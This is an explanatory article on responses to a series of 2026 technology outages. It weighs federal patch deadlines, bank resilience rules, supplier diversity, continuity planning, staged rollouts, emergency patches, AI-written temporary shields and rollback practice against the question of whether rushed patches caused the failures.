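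Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, doubted that a regulation that takes two or three years to write could keep up with AI. His objection is stronger against a law that sets technical rules for patching than against a review board, which can investigate whatever fails next.

Nick Leiserson, who cited a recent technology outage in testimony to two House Oversight subcommittees, asked Congress to strengthen institutions, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Upheaval, Action, Leadership*. CISA is an obvious candidate because it is short of staff and has no permanent leader. In November President Trump nominated Michael LoSapio, the security chief at the software company Palantir, to lead it. Without more staff, a new program or a stream of upgrade notices would leave the agency less time for its existing work.

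### Deadlines and guidance from federal agencies

CISA already influences how fast civilian agencies patch. On Friday, November 20, three days after the NSA's network failed, it added four entries to its catalog of flaws under attack and gave agencies until Monday to deal with them, according to Trent (2026) in *Security Check-in Quick Hits*. The flaws were in products from Broadcom, Cisco, Apache and SAP. CISA's 2021 rule normally allowed two weeks for new flaws, though the agency could shorten that.

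A weekend leaves little time to test a patch for an old system. But the order covered only four flaws, a tiny share of that month's total, and attackers were already using them. If agencies rush the patches for those four and test the rest normally, the deadline reduces the total amount of hurried work. That benefit is lost if managers treat every patch as equally urgent. The order also would not have affected NSANet, because CISA's directives don't cover national security systems.

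*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that CISA also issued guidance in December on containing break-ins by AI agents faster. Fast containment can itself cause small outages. If software disconnects a server because its behavior looks suspicious, the server's legitimate users lose service too.

In 2020 the Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators advised large banks to plan for outages by deciding how much disruption each critical service could tolerate, then testing whether they could stay within that limit. If a bank decided that customers could go without their accounts for four hours, its staff would have to practice restoring the service faster than that, and the bank would have to pay for spare equipment if they could not. Chase's outage lasted at least five hours by most indications, so it would have exceeded such a limit. The weakness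 of this approach is that each bank sets its own limit and can choose a generous one.

### Newer systems and more suppliers

Smith wants companies to modernize old infrastructure and coordinate better with the government. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton told the House that faster computing makes old systems out of date sooner, ABC News reports. Newer systems are usually easier to test and patch, which might have helped the NSA if its websites depended on an outdated version of PHP.

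Modernization would not have helped everywhere. Microsoft's more powerful machines fared worse than its older ones, and the ground stop happened while a contractor was replacing old equipment. Replacement is expensive, as the FAA's funding requests show, and each step is another change that can go wrong. Microsoft would also profit if customers bought newer systems, although that doesn't make Smith's advice wrong.

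The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, blames dependence on a few dominant cloud companies. EFF's *Outage Chaos* (2026) calls for effective antitrust laws and interoperability requirements, which would make competing services work together. A company could then move its files and accounts to another provider more easily, or split its staff between providers.

Using two providers would not have fixed Microsoft's servers, but fewer people might have lost email at once. The main drawback is that a company has to secure both services and train people to use both. A second provider also would not have helped the NSA or Chase, whose faulty software ran in the bank's own facilities.

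### How companies can keep working during an outage

Much of the best advice for company boards is older than the November outages. In 2023, US bank regulators advised banks to keep an inventory of their outside suppliers and to monitor most closely those that support critical services. Other companies can do the same by listing each important task, such as paying wages, and every service it depends on.

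The list has to include indirect dependencies. A company might buy a separate chat service to use when Microsoft 365 fails, then discover during an outage that employees sign in to it with their Microsoft accounts. The list takes staff time to make and goes out of date whenever a supplier changes its own suppliers. A simple check is to block Microsoft 365 on a few test computers for an afternoon and see what else stops working.

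Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged companies in 2025 to plan how they would operate without their computers and to keep the plans on paper. It had cyberattacks in mind, but an up-to-date paper phone list is just as useful when Outlook fails because of a bug.

An account at a second bank would have helped a business that had to pay its staff while Chase was down. If the business keeps $2 million there and earns one percentage point less interest, the account costs it $20,000 a year. The business also has to set up payroll at the second bank in advance, because adding hundreds of employees' account numbers during an outage could take longer than waiting for Chase.

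Some work has no safe manual substitute. United's pilots once calculated takeoff weights by hand, but an airline could go back to doing so only if its crews practiced it and had reliable figures for passengers and bags.

### How companies can change their systems more safely

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical guidance for the federal government and industry, recommended in 2022 that organizations treat patching as routine preventive maintenance. It advised them to plan separately for ordinary patches, emergency patches, temporary protection while a patch is unavailable, and systems that cannot be patched.

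If emergency patches are installed separately from routine upgrades, a fix for a flaw under attack doesn't have to wait for 40 unrelated changes, and those changes don't skip their tests because they're bundled with it. If the system fails after an emergency patch, engineers have only one change to examine. The drawback is more frequent maintenance, often with a restart each time. This approach doesn't work when the vendor delivers everything in one package, as Microsoft normally does with Windows, or when managers label too many patches as emergencies.

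#### Installing patches in stages

A staged rollout might have limited Apple's or Chase's outage if a recent change caused it and the fault appeared quickly. A staged rollout did not catch Microsoft's defect in July, and the FAA's contractor had already safely connected dozens of similar devices before El Dorado.

The usual objection to patching in stages is that attackers can still reach the machines patched last. Suppose a company patches 1 percent of its servers immediately, brings the total to 10 percent after one hour, to half after five hours, and to all of them after 29 hours. Half of its servers then remain exposed for more than a day, which is longer than the researcher needed in October to break into an unpatched PHP server.

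The company can protect its most exposed servers by patching them first, but customers will notice if those servers break. It is often better to patch a few public servers, watch them for an hour, and finish that group before moving on to internal machines. The schedule can be shorter when attacks have already begun.

Temporary protection could give staff more time to test patches. OpenAI and Cisco have released Shirudo, an open-source Linux tool that uses AI to write small "shields" that block attacks without taking the service down, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Cisco Unveil AI-Assisted Linux Security Tool to Block Exploits* (2026). For example, if a program can't safely handle a name longer than 100 characters, a shield might stop longer names from reaching it until the patch is ready.

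However, the shield is also a hurried change. If it is too strict, it could block legitimate users, and it may miss a second way to reach the same flaw. Shirudo would not have helped with Microsoft's Windows servers. A company that relies on such shields for months is only postponing its patching.

#### Practicing rollback and deciding who can stop

Staff rehearse a rollback by installing a change on a test system, removing it, and measuring how long the system takes to recover. The test system has to be a realistic copy, which can be expensive. Staff also need to check the data, because the old version may be unable to read records the new one saved. A well-practiced rollback can shorten an outage caused by that day's change, but it would not have helped Microsoft, whose defect was months old.

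Someone also needs the authority to delay a patch or stop an installation. That decision is hard to make fairly at 2 a.m., when the technician wants to finish and the manager is asleep, so a company can agree on rules in advance. For example, one named person may delay a patch for up to 72 hours but must protect the exposed system in the meantime, and a senior executive has to approve any longer delay. If that person is responsible only for outages, and another department for break-ins, the delays will tend to be too long.

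A similar rule might have prevented the ground stop. If the contractor had required technicians to stop after a second failed attempt at a site and have someone test the fiber line, the technician in El Dorado would have had a clear reason not to force the device through. Stopping would have required another site visit.

### Which proposals depend on the patching account

Several measures are useful whether or not rushed patches caused the outages, but the cause affects what else companies should do.

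| Proposal | If rushed patches were the main cause | If they were not |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | Helps little, because urgent patches leave little time for it | Could help explain failures during planned work |
| Review board | Could find out which tests staff skipped | Could find the actual causes |
| Free AI models for infrastructure operators | Could cause more outages unless operators also get help with testing | Could prevent attacks with less risk of disruption |
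| Separate emergency patches and temporary shields | Reduce the need to rush everything else | Still help against attacks, but would prevent fewer outages |
| Supplier lists, backups and practiced rollback | Shorten outages or limit their effects | Do the same |
| Slower patching | Could prevent outages, at the price of more exposure to attack | Adds exposure for little benefit |

Slower patching is the riskiest response to adopt before the causes are clear, because it leaves more time for break-ins, which can do lasting harm. Equifax could not retrieve the data stolen in its breach, whereas Delta could restart its computers and fly again after the 2024 CrowdStrike failure. The financial losses were similar, with Delta putting its own at about $500 million and Equifax agreeing in 2019 to pay at least $575 million. Smith, who thinks haste is making outages more likely, still advises people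 to install updates on their phones and laptops promptly.
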